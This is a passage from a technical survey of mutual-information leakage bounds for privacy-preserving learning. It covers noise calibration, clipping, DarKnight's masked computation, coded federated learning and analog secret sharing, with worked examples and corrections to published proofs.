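### Choosing the noise for a budget

A participant who has set a leakage budget can work backwards to the noise. As the noise variance grows, the capacity falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one variance matches any given budget. If the eigenvalues are all equal to $P$ and the budget is $\beta$ bits, the answer is

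$$\sigma^2 = \frac{P}{2^{2\beta/d}-1}$$

If the eigenvalues differ, there is usually no simple formula for the noise variance needed to reach a given limit, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For example, if an update has eigenvalues 15 and 3, a noise variance of 1 limits the leakage to 2 + 1 = 3 bits, and a noise variance of about 2.43 limits it to 2 bits.

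Keeping total leakage below a fixed limit requires more noise in larger models. With signal variance $P = 1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 100$, each coordinate leaks at most 0.0072 bits, but a million uncorrelated coordinates can leak about 7,180 bits. An uncompressed MNIST image has 6,272 bits, so this much noise doesn't rule out leaking a whole image. Limiting the total to 100 bits would require a noise variance of about 7,200, and limiting it to one bit would require about 721,000.

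### Why rank matters more than model size

The million coordinates in that example all vary independently. If the update varies in only a few directions, most eigenvalues are zero and add nothing to the limit. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the *rank* of the covariance matrix. If an update depends linearly on ten numbers in the participant's data, its covariance has rank at most ten, however many parameters the model has.

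The table keeps the update's total variance at one million and the noise variance at 100, and changes only the number of directions.

| Directions in which the update varies | Variance in each | Leakage limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 7,180 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,730 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.6 |

Concentrating the variance in fewer directions lowers the limit, because the limit grows only logarithmically with the variance in each direction. Doubling the variance in a direction where it already far exceeds the noise adds only about half a bit, while spreading the same extra variance over new directions adds much more.

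*FedAttr* uses this in a bound for fine-tuning language models. The bound multiplies the logarithm by the dimension of the subspace in which updates vary, and it doesn't include the parameter count. It has a second term because the noise in that protocol is only approximately normal.

If a participant knows only the update's total size, the worst case is that the variance is spread evenly, as in the first row. *TADP-RME* (2026) states the limit in this form:

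$$I \le \frac{d}{2}\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2$ is the average squared length of the update. As $d$ grows, this rises towards a ceiling of $\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, or about $0.72\,\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2/\sigma^2$ bits. If the update's average squared length is fixed, then, even an unlimited number of parameters can't push the leakage past that ceiling.

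*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) proves a more flexible version of the ceiling. It replaces the length of the update with its distance from any prediction the observer could already have made, such as a guess based on earlier messages, so the predictable part of the update doesn't raise the ceiling.

Low rank can also reduce the amount of noise needed, if the participant adds noise only in the directions where the update varies. *PAC Privacy* (2022) proves the capacity bound for normal noise of any shape and proposes making the noise variance in each direction proportional to the square root of the update's variance there:

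$$b_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}$$

Each direction then leaks at most $\tfrac12\lambda_i/b_i$ nats, because $\ln(1+x)$ never exceeds $x$. The ratios $\lambda_i/b_i$ add up to 1, so the total leakage is at most half a nat, or 0.72 bits. For the ten-direction update in the table, this noise has a total variance of 10 million. Equal noise on all million parameters would need a total variance of about 950 billion to meet the same limit.

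Shaping noise this way is risky if the participant gets the directions wrong, because any direction that carries data but no noise can leak infinitely many bits.

### Adding noise to the data

Tan and colleagues list two practical problems with adding noise to updates. The first is the size of the covariance matrix, which would have about 18 quadrillion entries for their largest model, with 134 million parameters. The second is that the covariance changes whenever the model does, so the participant would have to recalculate it every round.

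Their solution is to add noise to the records and then train on the noisy records. If $D$ is the original data and $\widetilde D$ the noisy version, the update depends on $D$ only through $\widetilde D$, and the data processing inequality gives

$$I(D;\,\text{update}\mid\text{received model}) \le I(D;\widetilde D)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the data, so the participant needs to analyse the data's covariance matrix only once. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values each, this matrix has about 9.4 million entries.

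They illustrate the difference with a model that has one parameter $W$ and the loss $F = W^2D$, where $D$ is normal with mean −1 and variance 1. The gradient is $2WD$, with variance $4W^2$. The budget is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

At $W = 2$, the gradient's variance is 16. Solving $\tfrac12\ln(1+16/\sigma^2) = 1$ gives $\sigma^2 = 16/(e^2-1)$, about 2.5. Now the participant takes a gradient step of size 1, using the mean value of $D$, and $W$ moves to 6. The gradient's variance is now 144. If the noise stays the same, the leakage is

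$$\tfrac12\ln\big(1+9(e^2-1)\big) \approx 2.03 \text{ nats, or } 2.94 \text{ bits}$$

This is twice the budget. At $W = 1$, the leakage would be only 0.48 nats, so the participant would be adding more noise than the budget requires.

If the participant instead adds noise with variance $1/(e^2-1)$, about 0.16, to $D$, the gradient becomes $2W$ times the noisy data. A change in $W$ scales the signal and the noise equally, so the leakage is exactly 1 nat at both $W = 2$ and $W = 6$. Parameter noise could limit the leakage equally well in this example, but the participant would have to recalculate its variance at every step.

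In larger models, data noise can be wasteful, because the limit covers everything in the noisy data, including parts that never affect the update. Suppose a photograph has 3,072 uncorrelated, equally variable values, and the budget is 300 nats (433 bits). If the update depends on only one value, it leaks less than 0.1 nats, but the participant has added enough noise to protect all 3,072.

Tan and colleagues calculate the data noise from the covariance of a single record. The budget therefore applies to each record, and a batch of 64 independent records could leak up to 64 times that budget in total. The limit also applies only to data that receives noise, so it does not cover the labels if participants train with unaltered ones.

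The limit on leakage also depends on whether participants reuse the noisy data. Tan and colleagues add up the budget over rounds, which is necessary if participants draw fresh noise each round. If a participant draws the noise once and always trains on the same noisy records, a single limit covers all of training, because every update comes from the same $\widetilde D$.

### Three ways to shape the noise

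Tan and colleagues propose three shapes for the data noise. The *Natural Channel* adds equal noise in every direction. The *White Channel* adds noise in proportion to the data's variance in each direction, so that every direction leaks the same amount. The *Personalized Channel* lets the participant choose the proportions. For photographs of faces, for example, Tan and colleagues give the area around the eyes 50 times the noise variance of the rest.

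Take data with two uncorrelated attributes, with variances 15 and 3, and a budget of 3 bits.

| Channel | Noise variance on the first attribute | On the second | Leakage limit for each, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| White | 2.14 | 0.43 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Personalized, weights 1 and 4 | 0.57 | 2.26 | 2.39 and 0.61 |

Measured in bits, the White Channel does not provide stronger protection overall, because all three rows add up to 3, although Tan and colleagues describe it as providing "much stronger protection". It protects the more variable attribute better and the other less well, and it uses more noise in total than the Natural Channel. Whether that is an improvement depends on which attribute is more sensitive.

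The Natural Channel leaves the main patterns in the data relatively clear. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Tan and colleagues report an eigenvalue of 222 for the most variable direction and 9.9 for the direction ranked ten places lower. With a noise variance of 100, the first direction can leak 0.84 bits and the second 0.07. The clearer patterns help the model learn, but they also help an attacker who wants the broad outline of a picture.

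The published equation for the Personalized Channel contains an error. It divides one logarithm by another where the derivation requires subtraction. With weights $w_i$, the correct condition for a budget of $\kappa$ nats is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\ln\det\big(\Sigma_D+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{diag}(w)\big)-\sum_i\ln(\sigma^2 w_i)\Big] = \kappa$$

where $\Sigma_D$ is the covariance of the data and $\mathrm{diag}(w)$ is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal. As the noise grows, the left-hand side falls to zero, as it should, but the published ratio approaches ½. Anyone who used the equation as printed would get noise that doesn't match the intended budget.

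### Where does the variance come from?

All these formulas depend on the variance of the update or the data, which participants rarely know. They can either enforce a maximum variance or estimate the true value.

*Clipping* enforces a maximum. If a gradient is longer than a chosen length $S$, the participant shrinks it to length $S$ and keeps its direction. The average squared length is then at most $S^2$, and so is the sum of the eigenvalues. Using the ceiling above,

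$$I \le \frac{S^2}{2\sigma^2}\text{ nats} \approx 0.72\,\frac{S^2}{\sigma^2}\text{ bits}$$

With $S = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, the whole update leaks at most 0.0072 bits, however many parameters the model has. The limit requires no assumptions about the data. It holds even if a malicious server rewrites the model to produce more revealing gradients, because the participant clips those gradients too.

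Hashemi and colleagues suggest clipping each coordinate to a fixed range instead. This also guarantees a limit, but the limit grows with the number of coordinates. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, a million of them can have a total variance of a million, which again gives a limit of 7,180 bits.

Tan and colleagues also derive a limit from clipping, but they drop a factor of ½ in the proof. Their limit of $S^2/\sigma^2$ nats is valid but twice as large as necessary. They extend it to the common form of differentially private training, in which a participant clips the gradient of each of the $B$ examples in a batch, adds noise to the sum and divides by $B$. Averaging independent examples divides the signal's variance by $B$, but it divides the noise variance by $B^2$. The limit for the batch is therefore $B$ times as large, or $BS^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats with the missing ½ restored. With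 $B = 64$, $S = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.64$, they report a capacity of 100 nats, whereas the corrected limit is 50.

They conclude that smaller batches are safer under this kind of training. But the limit per example stays the same, so larger batches raise only the total. If the participant instead adds a fixed amount of noise to the average, larger batches lower the limit, because averaging shrinks the signal but not the noise. In the example with a million coordinates, averaging 64 independent examples reduces the limit from 7,180 bits to 113.

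Clipping can call for far more noise than necessary if most gradients vary much less than $S$ allows. An estimate of the true variance avoids this, but gives a less certain limit. *PAC Privacy* sets out a procedure:

1. Draw many simulated datasets from the assumed distribution.
2. Compute the output, such as an update, for each one.
3. Calculate the covariance of the outputs and find its eigenvalues and directions.
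4. Add a safety margin to the eigenvalues, and choose the noise to match.

The resulting limit holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%, and only if the outputs have a known maximum length, so participants may need to clip anyway. The number of simulations must also grow with the number of parameters. A thousand simulated updates can show variation in at most 999 directions, so they reveal little about how updates vary in a model with a million parameters.

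A version that needs less computation estimates only the average squared distance between the updates from two simulated datasets. For updates of length at most 1, a safety margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it takes about 2,400 simulations regardless of model size. The participant then has to add equal noise in every direction. This noise is smaller than clipping alone would require only if the update's total variance is below 0.45. Clipping guarantees a total variance of at most 1. Both versions depend on the simulated datasets resembling the real ones.

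If a participant estimates the variance from its own private records, the amount of noise depends on the secret, which the derivation doesn't allow. *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (2026) deals with this problem in quantum computing by replacing $1+P/\sigma^2$ with the average total variance divided by the geometric mean of the noise variance. Suppose a clinic always sends zero plus noise, with noise variance 1 if a patient has a certain condition and 4 if not, and both are equally likely. The signal has no variance, so the ordinary formula gives a limit of zero. But an observer who sees a large value can infer that the patient probably doesn't have the condition, and the corrected formula gives a limit of $\tfrac12\log_2(2.5/2) \approx 0.16$ bits.

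The correction works only if the noise is normally distributed. *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* gives a counterexample in which two equally likely secrets produce outputs with the same mean and variance but no values in common. The formula gives zero leakage, although the observer always learns the secret. Participants can avoid the problem by setting the noise from public data or a fixed clipping length.

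## What do random coefficients add to the protection?

A participant can combine several records and noise into one message, multiplying each record and the noise by its own coefficient to set the proportions. If the coefficients are random and secret, an attacker also has to work out how the participant mixed the records.

### One mixed message

Suppose a message combines $K$ independent inputs, each with variance $P$, and a noise term $R$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

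$$M = \alpha_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_KX_K+\alpha_rR$$

An attacker who knows the coefficients and every input except $X_1$ can subtract the known inputs, which leaves $\alpha_1X_1+\alpha_rR$. The Gaussian bound then gives

$$I(X_1;M) \le \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\alpha_1^2P}{\alpha_r^2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the limit, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With $P=1$, $\sigma^2=9$, $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_r=1$, the limit is 0.5 bits. Raising $\alpha_r$ to 3 lowers it to 0.08 bits.

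This limit also holds for an attacker who knows fewer inputs or doesn't know the coefficients. If $X_2$ is normally distributed, unknown and has coefficient 1, it acts as extra noise and reduces the 0.5 bits to 0.46. Secrecy can therefore lower the leakage, but the limit doesn't depend on secrecy. For example, the gradient-checking system of Hashemi and colleagues multiplies the noise by +1 for one processor and −1 for the other, and both processors may know these coefficients.

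### Masking data for untrusted processors

Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware*, use such mixtures to train models in the cloud. Their system, DarKnight, decrypts the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the cloud operator can't read. That environment is slow, so DarKnight passes the heavy multiplications to ordinary graphics processors. It mixes $K$ images and one noise vector into $K+1$ messages, sends each to a different graphics processor, and undoes the mixing when the results return.

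With a single input, this takes two messages. Suppose the input is 3, the noise is 100, and the layer multiplies by 2. One processor receives 3 + 100 = 103 and returns 206. The other receives 3 − 100 = −97 and returns −194. The average of the two results is 6, the correct answer, because the noise cancels.

Because the noise cancels, it affects accuracy only through rounding. Training VGG16, an image model, this way was more than eight times as fast as training it entirely inside the trusted environment. The gain was smaller for ResNet152 (4.2 times) and MobileNetV2 (2.2 times), where more of the training time goes to operations that have to stay inside.

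Hashemi and colleagues prove that a message leaks at most

$$\frac{KC^2\,\bar\alpha^2}{2\,\underline\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}$$

about one value of an image. Here $C$ is the largest size a value can have, and $\bar\alpha$ and $\underline\alpha$ are the largest and smallest coefficients in absolute value. For independent images, the limit is $K$ times larger than it needs to be, because the proof actually bounds the leakage about all $K$ images together. For identical images, it can be too small by the same factor, because their contributions add up.

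The coefficients can't be completely random, since a noise coefficient close to zero would leave the data exposed. Hashemi and colleagues keep $\bar\alpha^2/\underline\alpha^2$ below 10. They also recommend orthogonal mixing matrices, which keep rounding errors small, but orthogonality alone doesn't protect the data. The identity matrix, for example, is orthogonal but would send each image to a processor unmixed and without noise.

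The bound covers only the masked inputs. To compute the parameter updates, the processors also receive the error signals, which have no noise. In a typical classifier, the last layer's error signal is negative only for the correct class, so it reveals the label.

A version of the scheme for colluding processors uses one noise vector for each colluder. Its bound requires the noise coefficients in each message to have a minimum total size, but this doesn't prevent colluders from cancelling most of the noise by combining their messages. Suppose two processors receive $x+r_1$ and $2x+r_1+0.00001\,r_2$, where each noise term has a standard deviation of 20,000. Each message hides $x$ well on its own. But subtracting the first from the second gives $x+0.00001\,r_2$, whose noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The bound would have to depend on the least noisy combination that the colluders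 can form.

### Is leakage below rounding error perfect privacy?

With two images per mixture and a noise variance of 400 million, Hashemi and colleagues report a leakage limit of $5\times10^{-8}$. This is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, and they call it "perfect privacy". Their formula gives half that limit, $2.5\times10^{-8}$ nats or $3.6\times10^{-8}$ bits.

Perfect privacy normally means zero mutual information, and rounding error is the wrong standard for judging how close a scheme comes to it. Rounding error measures how far a stored number is from its true value, while mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty. If rounding error were the threshold, a scheme that switched to 16-bit arithmetic could leak about 8,000 times as much and still count as perfectly private.

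Rounding also doesn't erase the data from the message. Near 20,000, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.002 apart, so a pixel value between 0 and 1 can shift the message by up to about 500 steps. If rounding removed the pixel, the trusted environment couldn't recover the correct result.

The leakage is still very small. The limit applies to each value separately, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the limit for one masked copy is 0.0054 bits. If training uses the photograph 100 times with fresh noise, the total rises to 0.54 bits, and the masked inputs of deeper layers add more.

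Hashemi and colleagues also measured what the noise did to accuracy when already-trained models classified ImageNet photographs.

| Noise mean | Noise variance | VGG16, % correct | ResNet152, % correct | MobileNetV2, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 64.26 | 72.93 | 64.96 |
| 4,000 | 16 million | 64.23 | 72.46 | 64.99 |
| 10,000 | 25 million | 64.25 | 72.35 | 64.81 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 64.25 | 71.87 | 64.54 |
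| 0 | 400 million | 64.24 | 72.24 | 64.87 |

The mean of the noise adds no protection, because the bound on leakage depends only on the variance. Noise with zero mean and a variance of 400 million gave the lowest bound, and every model except VGG16 was more accurate with this noise than with noise that had a mean of 10,000 and a variance of 100 million.

### Sharing coded data to cope with slow devices

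Random mixing was first used in federated learning to save time. The slowest device holds up a server that waits for every update, but ignoring slow devices would leave their data out of training. CodedFedL, the protocol of Prakash and colleagues, therefore has each device upload a small set of mixed records before training starts. When a device misses a deadline, the server estimates its gradient from the mixed records.

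Write $X$ for a device's records, one per row, and $Y$ for their labels. The device draws a matrix $G$ of random coefficients with mean 0 and variance 1, and uploads $GX$ and $GY$, each with $c$ coded rows. For a linear model with parameters $W$, the gradient on the coded data is

$$\tfrac1c(GX)^\top(GXW-GY) = X^\top\Big(\tfrac1cG^\top G\Big)(XW-Y)$$

The squares of the coefficients average 1 and the products of different coefficients average 0, so the middle matrix is the identity on average, which leaves the ordinary gradient $X^\top(XW-Y)$. CodedFedL also gives more weight to records whose gradients are likely to arrive late.

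In simulations with 30 devices, training that waited for every device took 501 hours to reach 93.3% accuracy on MNIST. CodedFedL took 93 hours with coded data a fifth the size of the original batch. Training that ignored the slowest fifth of the devices never reached that accuracy, because each device held images of only one or two digits.

The server now holds a scrambled copy of everyone's data, and early arguments that this is safe were weak. *Differential Privacy with Compression* (2009) describes two of them. The first is that recovering $X$ from fewer mixed rows means solving a system with more unknowns than equations, but such a system can still reveal something, such as the sum of two people's incomes. The second is that the information per data value approaches zero as the dataset grows. Showkatbakhsh, Karakus and Diggavi (2019), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-off of Linear Regression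 under Random Projections and Additive Noise*, object that this doesn't necessarily protect individual values. The average can be close to zero even if one person's values leak completely.

*Stochastic Coded Federated Learning* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the mixture. Each device uploads $GX+N$ and the noise-free labels $GY$, where every entry of $N$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$.

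### Can other people's records serve as noise?

Sun and colleagues state the leakage about one entry of $X$ as

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{c}{h^2+\sigma^2}\Big)$$

To find $h^2$, take one feature, add up its squares over all the records and leave out the largest. Repeat this for every feature, and $h^2$ is the smallest total. The formula comes from Showkatbakhsh and colleagues, who derive it as follows:

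1. The attacker knows every entry except one, $x$, which lies between −1 and 1.
2. In each coded row, the feature containing $x$ appears as $g_1x+\sum_{i\ne1}g_ix_i$ plus noise. The attacker knows the other values $x_i$ but not their coefficients $g_i$, so the sum acts as extra noise with variance $\sum_{i\neq 1} x_i^2$, which is at least $h^2$.
3. Suppose the attacker also learns $g_1$ for every row. The attacker then has $c$ noisy readings of $x$, and the squares of their coefficients add up to $c$ on average. The Gaussian bound gives the formula.

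With 1,000 coded rows and $h^2=2{,}000$, the formula gives 0.29 bits without added noise. With $\sigma^2=8{,}000$, it gives 0.07 bits.

The attacker in step 3 knows the coefficients of the target record but not those of the others. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues tried to improve the result by keeping the target's coefficients secret too, but the known bound for that case was no better. In this example, that bound is 0.36 bits.

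However, the proof has a gap. Step 2 accounts for only the feature that contains $x$, on the grounds that the other features are independent of it once the data are known. But a device mixes every feature with the same $G$, so the other features provide information about the coefficients.

Suppose a device holds 2,002 records with two features each. In 2,001 of them, both features equal 1. In the remaining record, the second feature is 0 and the first is $x$, which is ½ or 1 with equal probability. With 1,000 coded rows and no added noise, $h^2$ is 2,000 and the formula again gives 0.29 bits. But if the server subtracts the second coded feature from the first, the other 2,001 records cancel and leave $g_1x$ in every row. The average square of these numbers is close to ¼ if $x$ is ½ and close to 1 if $x$ is 1, so the server can infer $x$ and the true leakage is almost exactly 1 bit.

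If the server had only the first coded feature, it would learn roughly 0.00001 bits. Secret coefficients therefore protect a single feature very well, but a second feature can undo that protection. This gap also affects CodedFedL, whose privacy analysis relies on the same result.

A limit that avoids the problem gives the attacker all of $G$ from the start. The attacker can then subtract every known record, and only the added noise remains:

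$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

| What the attacker knows about the coefficients | Limit without noise, in bits | Limit with $\sigma^2=8{,}000$, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only those of the target record (published formula, unsafe with several features) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| All of them | Infinite | 0.085 |

When the added noise is much larger than $h^2$, the two limits are close, so keeping $G$ secret adds little protection. Without added noise, the protection depends entirely on keeping $G$ secret.

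### Inferring the coefficients from known records

Attackers who know some of the records can try to infer $G$. Sun and colleagues tested an attack that estimates the coefficients from a small set of known samples and then decodes the rest of the data. Adding noise made the reconstructions worse, which is the reason they give for using it.

Without noise, each coded row gives an attacker one equation per feature, and the unknowns are the row's coefficients, one per record. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, each device holds 2,500 images with 4,096 features each. An attacker who knows every value but one has 4,095 equations that don't involve the missing value, and 2,500 unknowns. Unless too many features duplicate one another, the attacker can calculate $G$ exactly and then solve for the missing value. For MNIST, each device holds 3,000 images with 2,000 features each, so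 there are too few equations to determine $G$. The attacker can still learn a great deal about $G$, as in the example with two features.

### A worst-case guarantee that depends on the data

Sun and colleagues present their formula as a case of MI-DP, which takes the worst case over every distribution of the data, but $h^2$ depends on the actual records. If only one patient on a device has a nonzero value for some feature, such as a rare diagnosis, $h^2$ is zero. The worst case has to include such datasets, so it can't count the other records as noise. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues avoid this by considering only distributions in which $h^2$ is at least as large as in the real database, so their guarantee is weaker than MI-DP.

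It also makes the noise level depend on private data. To meet a budget of $\varepsilon$ bits, the formula prescribes a noise variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{c}{2^{2\varepsilon}-1}-h^2$$

or no noise if this is negative. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues say their algorithm doesn't reveal this variance, in order to avoid extra leakage. But the server in Sun and colleagues' protocol needs the sum of the devices' noise variances to correct its gradients. It also knows the budget agreed with each device, so it can work out the sum of their $h^2$ values. With the limit $\tfrac12\log_2(1+c/\sigma^2)$, the noise doesn't depend on the data and both problems disappear.

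### What the limit leaves out

The noise-free labels could help an attacker infer $G$, but they don't weaken the corrected limit for features, which already assumes the attacker knows $G$. The labels themselves have no such protection. *Stochastic Coded Federated Learning with Convergence and Privacy Guarantees* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version of the work, presents the formula as the budget for sharing both features and labels, but the formula measures only leakage about features.

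Suppose the labels have one column per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, as in the experiments of Prakash and colleagues. If a device has no images of some class, that column of $GY$ is exactly zero, which reveals to the server that the class is missing. If the device has only one class, only one column is nonzero, which reveals every label. For each class that is present, the average of the squared entries in its column estimates the number of images. With 10,000 coded rows, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.4%.

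The limit also applies to one entry at a time. Sun and colleagues define leakage for a whole sample, but the proof they cite covers a single entry. For a sample with 2,000 independent entries, a limit of 0.069 bits per entry adds up to 138 bits.

The formula measures only the additional risk from uploading coded data. Devices also send the server ordinary updates without added noise in every round, and the formula doesn't include what those updates leak.

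### Correcting the gradient for the noise

Noise in the features distorts the gradient on the coded data. The gradient multiplies the noisy features by themselves, so the noise doesn't average out. It adds $\sigma^2W$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the total noise variance over all devices. Sun and colleagues have the server subtract this amount. For example, for one record with $x=1$ and $y=2$, the true gradient at $W=3$ is $x(xW-y)=1$. With a noise variance of 0.5, the coded gradient averages 2.5, and subtracting 0.5 × 3 gives 1 again.

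The server then averages the corrected gradient with the updates that arrived on time, scaled up for devices that often miss the deadline. After $R$ rounds, the shorter paper bounds the expected gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{4\phi^2\rho}{R}}+\frac{2\phi^2\zeta}{R}$$

Here $\phi$ limits the length of the parameter vector, $\zeta$ limits the total size of the data, and $\rho$ limits the variance of the gradient. As $R$ grows, the gap should shrink to zero.

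That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof needs gradient errors that average to zero in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The devices draw $G$ and $N$ only once, before training, so the same errors recur in every round. Suppose two records both have $x=1$, with labels 0 and 2. The best model is $W=1$. If the only coded row has coefficients 1 and 2, it contains $x=3$ and $y=4$. The true gradient is $2W-2$ and the coded one is $9W-12$, so their average is zero at $W=14/11$, or about 1.27. Training settles at that value, however many rounds it runs. More coded rows or fresh coefficients in each round would usually bring the result closer to 1, but fresh coefficients would leak more.

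### How many coded rows?

The bound on $\rho$ still helps to show how the number of coded rows affects the error. Two of its terms are

$$\frac{(m+m^2)\,\zeta\kappa}{c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(d+d^2)\,n\,\sigma^4\phi^2}{c}$$

for $m$ records, $d$ features and $n$ devices, where $\kappa$ limits the squared prediction error and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance on each device. The term with $\zeta\kappa$ comes from the random mixing and the other from the added noise.

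Sun and colleagues observe that more coded rows improve the model but increase the leakage. This holds if the noise stays the same. If the leakage budget stays the same instead, the corrected limit requires $\sigma^2=c/(2^{2\varepsilon}-1)$, so the noise variance grows in proportion to $c$. The noise term then becomes

$$\frac{(d+d^2)\,n\,\phi^2\,c}{(2^{2\varepsilon}-1)^2}$$

Doubling the number of coded rows now halves the mixing term and doubles the noise term. The best number of rows is therefore intermediate, and it is smaller for tighter budgets.

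Showkatbakhsh and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments on random data with 10,000 records. Fewer coded rows gave a smaller error under strict budgets, while more rows gave a smaller error under loose ones. At a budget of 0.5 bits, mixing also beat adding noise directly to each record. Part of this advantage comes from the credit for $h^2$, which let them add less noise than the corrected limit requires.

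Some of the advantage would remain without that credit. Adding noise directly to $n$ records at the same budget increases the diagonal of $X^\top X$, the matrix from which regression computes its solution, by $n/(2^{2\varepsilon}-1)$. With $c$ coded rows, the increase is only $c/(2^{2\varepsilon}-1)$ on average, so mixing the records into fewer rows reduces the distortion from noise.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

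Sun and colleagues simulated 20 devices, each with a narrow range of classes and 10,000 coded rows. With a noise variance of 0.25, their method reached higher accuracy in the available time than CodedFedL, ordinary federated averaging, or a method that trains only on the coded data. It also had the highest accuracy at every budget they tried.

These budgets allowed a lot of leakage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy kept improving until the budget passed about 8 bits per value, enough to distinguish 256 levels of every feature. On MNIST, accuracy kept rising with the budget. With 10,000 coded rows, a noise variance of 0.25 gives a corrected limit of 7.6 bits per value, and a budget of half a bit would require a variance of 10,000.

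Very noisy coded data can be worse than none. Sun and colleagues also designed a payment scheme in which the server rewards devices for adding less noise. When the total reward was small, devices added so much noise that the model did worse than ordinary federated averaging, which uses no coded data. One likely reason is that the server always gives the coded gradient half the weight, however noisy it is.

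### Random weights without added noise

Nodes on a network can use random coefficients in the training algorithm itself. *Dynamics based Privacy Preservation in Decentralized Optimization* (Gao, Wang and Nedić, 2022) studies algorithms in which each node keeps a copy of the model and a running estimate $y$ of the total gradient, and exchanges both with its neighbours. If the coefficients are fixed, a neighbour can often work out a node's gradient. For example, in one common algorithm, each node multiplies its gradient by a fraction that depends only on how many neighbours it sends to, so anyone who knows that number can undo the multiplication.

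Gao and colleagues randomise the step sizes and weights for the first $K$ rounds. A node that holds $y=5$ might draw a weight of −3, send −15 to its neighbour and keep 20. The individual messages look arbitrary, but the shares still add up to 5, so the network's total is correct. After round $K$, the nodes return to ordinary weights. The algorithm converges to the exact optimum if the step size is small enough and the combined loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction). The random rounds delay convergence, but the error still shrinks at least geometrically.

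Their privacy guarantee is *unidentifiability*, which means that an observer shouldn't be able to distinguish a node's gradient function from the same function shifted by any constant vector, because some permitted choice of random weights would produce the same messages. They prove this for a node with at least two neighbours, provided the observers don't collude. The proof shifts another neighbour's gradient by the opposite amount, so the total stays the same.

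This guarantee concerns which gradients are possible, while mutual information also depends on how likely they are. In the first round, a neighbour receives the node's gradient multiplied by a random step size. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is either 1 or 100, with equal probability, and the step size comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the neighbour receives 0.5, both values remain possible, but the odds are 88 to 1 in favour of 1. On average, the message leaks 0.92 of the available 1 bit. Even unidentifiability fails when the coordinate is zero, because zero multiplied by any step size is still zero.

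Gao and colleagues assume that observers know all the weights and step sizes after round $K$, so the later rounds reveal more. In those rounds, a neighbour can recover $y$ from the messages and calculate exactly how much the node's gradient changed between two known models. Shifting the whole gradient function by a constant doesn't affect this change, so the guarantee doesn't protect it.

In a linear regression with one parameter $w$, the gradient is $(\sum x_i^2)\,w-\sum x_iy_i$. An observer who knows two successive values of $w$ and the change in the gradient can calculate $\sum x_i^2$ exactly. If the data are continuous, this leaks an infinite number of bits, even though $\sum x_iy_i$ can remain unidentifiable.

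## How much more can a group of colluding nodes learn?

A limit on what one node learns from one message may not hold for a group of colluding nodes, because they can cancel noise that they share, as the two processors in DarKnight's single-input example could. *Secret sharing* protects against colluding groups of up to a chosen size $t$ by mixing $t$ independent noise terms into every message. With real or complex numbers, this protection is never perfect, and its strength depends on which nodes collude.

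### Secret sharing with complex numbers

Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, in *Analog Secret Sharing with Applications to Private Distributed Learning*, consider a trusted master that holds the data and wants $N$ honest-but-curious servers to do the computing. To hide a value $s$ between $-r$ and $r$, the master draws $t$ complex noise terms, each normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2/t$. It sends server $i$ the share

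$$y_i = s + n_1\omega_i + n_2\omega_i^2 + \dots + n_t\omega_i^t$$

The multipliers $\omega_i$ are the $N$-th *roots of unity*, the complex numbers that equal 1 when raised to the power $N$. They are evenly spaced around the unit circle. Every server applies the same polynomial $f$, of degree $D$, to its share and returns the result. If there are at least $Dt+1$ servers, the master can recover $f(s)$ just by averaging the results, because every term containing noise cancels.

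Suppose the master wants the square of 3 and uses three servers and one noise term, $n=100$. The shares are 103 and −47 ± 86.6i. Their squares are 10,609 and about −5,291 ∓ 8,141i, which average to 9.

Choosing the multipliers from a circle gives every server the same amount of noise. *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication over Complex Numbers* (Makkonen and Hollanti, 2022) points out that with real multipliers of different sizes, some servers would get less noise and learn more than others. Real multipliers also make decoding numerically unstable as the number of servers grows.

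The total noise in one share has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average square of $s$ is at most $r^2$. The Gaussian bound for complex numbers therefore gives

$$I(s;y_i) \le \log_2\Big(1+\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

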